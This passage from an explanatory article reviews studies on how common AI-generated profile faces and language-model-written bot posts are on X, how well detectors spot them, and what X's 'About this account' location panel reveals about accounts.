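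To estimate how common generated faces were, Yang and colleagues used a program to search the profile pictures of 254,275 accounts active on 1 June 2023 for eyes in the position expected of such faces. It picked out 1,181 pictures. Two of the researchers inspected each one and agreed that only 54 were very probably generated, or 113 counting less certain cases, which is 0.021% to 0.044% of the sample. About nine in ten of the pictures the program picked out were therefore probably genuine photographs or other images.

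Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, used a different method on nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures and estimated that 0.052% were AI-generated. This is close to the estimate by Yang and colleagues, which they describe as a lower bound. Newer image generators don't place the eyes in the same position in every image or leave the same visible flaws, so Yang and colleagues' method would have missed most faces made by these generators. Both estimates date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how common generated pictures are on X today.

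### Generated text and simulated bots

Language models can write bios and posts as easily as image generators make faces. In one test, Ng and Carley had three open models write 20 tweets each about the coronavirus and scored them with BotHunter. The average score was 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.15, just below their cut-off for labeling bots. The test covered only 60 tweets and no profiles.

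*Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) describes a larger simulation, in which 45,745 accounts argued about a fictional song contest in posts written by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. A bot detector gave the accounts an average score of 0.36 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The standard deviation can't exceed 0.48 for that average, so most accounts must have scored close to 0 or 1. The detector therefore probably rated a majority of them as clearly human and a large minority as clearly automated.

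The simulated posts differed from those of real bots and real people. They contained almost no emotional words or swearing, but about twice as many first-person pronouns and more than three times as many hashtags. More detailed instructions to the model narrowed some of these gaps. Simulated accounts have no real followers or joining dates, so the experiment can't show whether such bots would look human on those measures.

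In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models imitate replies that people had written on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after the researchers tried several ways to make the replies more human, a program could tell them from real ones 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replies on X were the hardest to tell apart. Most of the models were small, and much stronger ones exist now, though the largest model the researchers tested was no more human-like than the others.

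A program that is right 75% of the time isn't reliable enough to judge one reply. If its errors were independent, a majority verdict on eleven replies by the same account would be right about 97% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model tends to repeat itself, but *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) similarly found that generated posts can be plausible individually and still show consistent patterns in bulk. In the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, people who discussed politics with language-model bots on Mastodon misjudged who was a bot 58% of the time.

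Research from 2026 has not settled how realistic such bots can be. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites work that calls language-model agents "recognizably unhuman" at best. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which presents a detector for bots run by language models, still uses profile data because its developers consider it informative. Profile data may well be informative if operators improve what their bots write but neglect the rest of the account, since a better language model doesn't change an account's age.

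### What X now shows about an account

X now displays some information that account owners don't write themselves. On 21 November 2025, it began introducing a panel called "About this account", according to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025). Users open it by clicking the joining date, which profiles already showed. According to NDTV, the panel also shows where the account is based, how many times its username has changed and when it last changed, and how the owner connects to X, for example through a particular app store. Social Media Today reports that X infers the location from the account's IP addresses and that owners can choose to show a region instead of a country.

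Within days, people found that prominent accounts posing as American were apparently based elsewhere. Axios (2025) described a pro-Trump account with more than 50,000 followers that appeared to be in Nigeria, and another, @American, that appeared to be in Pakistan. X later suspended @American, though Michigan Public (2025) could not establish which policy it had broken. The misinformation researcher Renée DiResta told the broadcaster that the owners' motives were largely financial. X pays popular accounts a share of its revenue, so people can earn money by writing about American politics even if they have no interest in the outcome.

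The panel does not show whether software runs an account. A person in Lagos who pretends to live in Texas is a troll, and a bot whose owner lives in Texas would have a matching location. The location can also be wrong, as users have complained, and a mismatch may only mean that someone has moved abroad or uses a virtual private network, which can hide where a person connects from. Human Rights Watch warned that the feature endangers journalists and activists who have fled their countries.

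Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, used the panel to compare the profiles of 8,200 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and mentioned American politics in their bios. X placed half of these accounts in the United States and half elsewhere.

The accounts that X placed abroad were newer than the American accounts, had fewer followers and followed fewer accounts, but the differences were small. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, a foreign account would be newer than an American one about 62% of the time and have fewer followers about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A reader therefore could not tell much from an account's age or follower count.

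The accounts that X located abroad were also about 15 percentage points more likely to have changed their username. Zannettou and colleagues found the opposite pattern among Russian trolls. The two groups may have had different purposes. The accounts located abroad in 2025 posted more about scams and cryptocurrency than the American ones, but were no more left-wing or right-wing.

After the panel appeared, accounts shown as based abroad posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the American accounts' trend. The fall was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% in Asia, but close to zero in Europe, where more of the owners may be Americans who had moved. Engagement per post did not change detectably. Chuai and colleagues suggest that most readers never saw the new information because X shows it on the profile, not beside the post.
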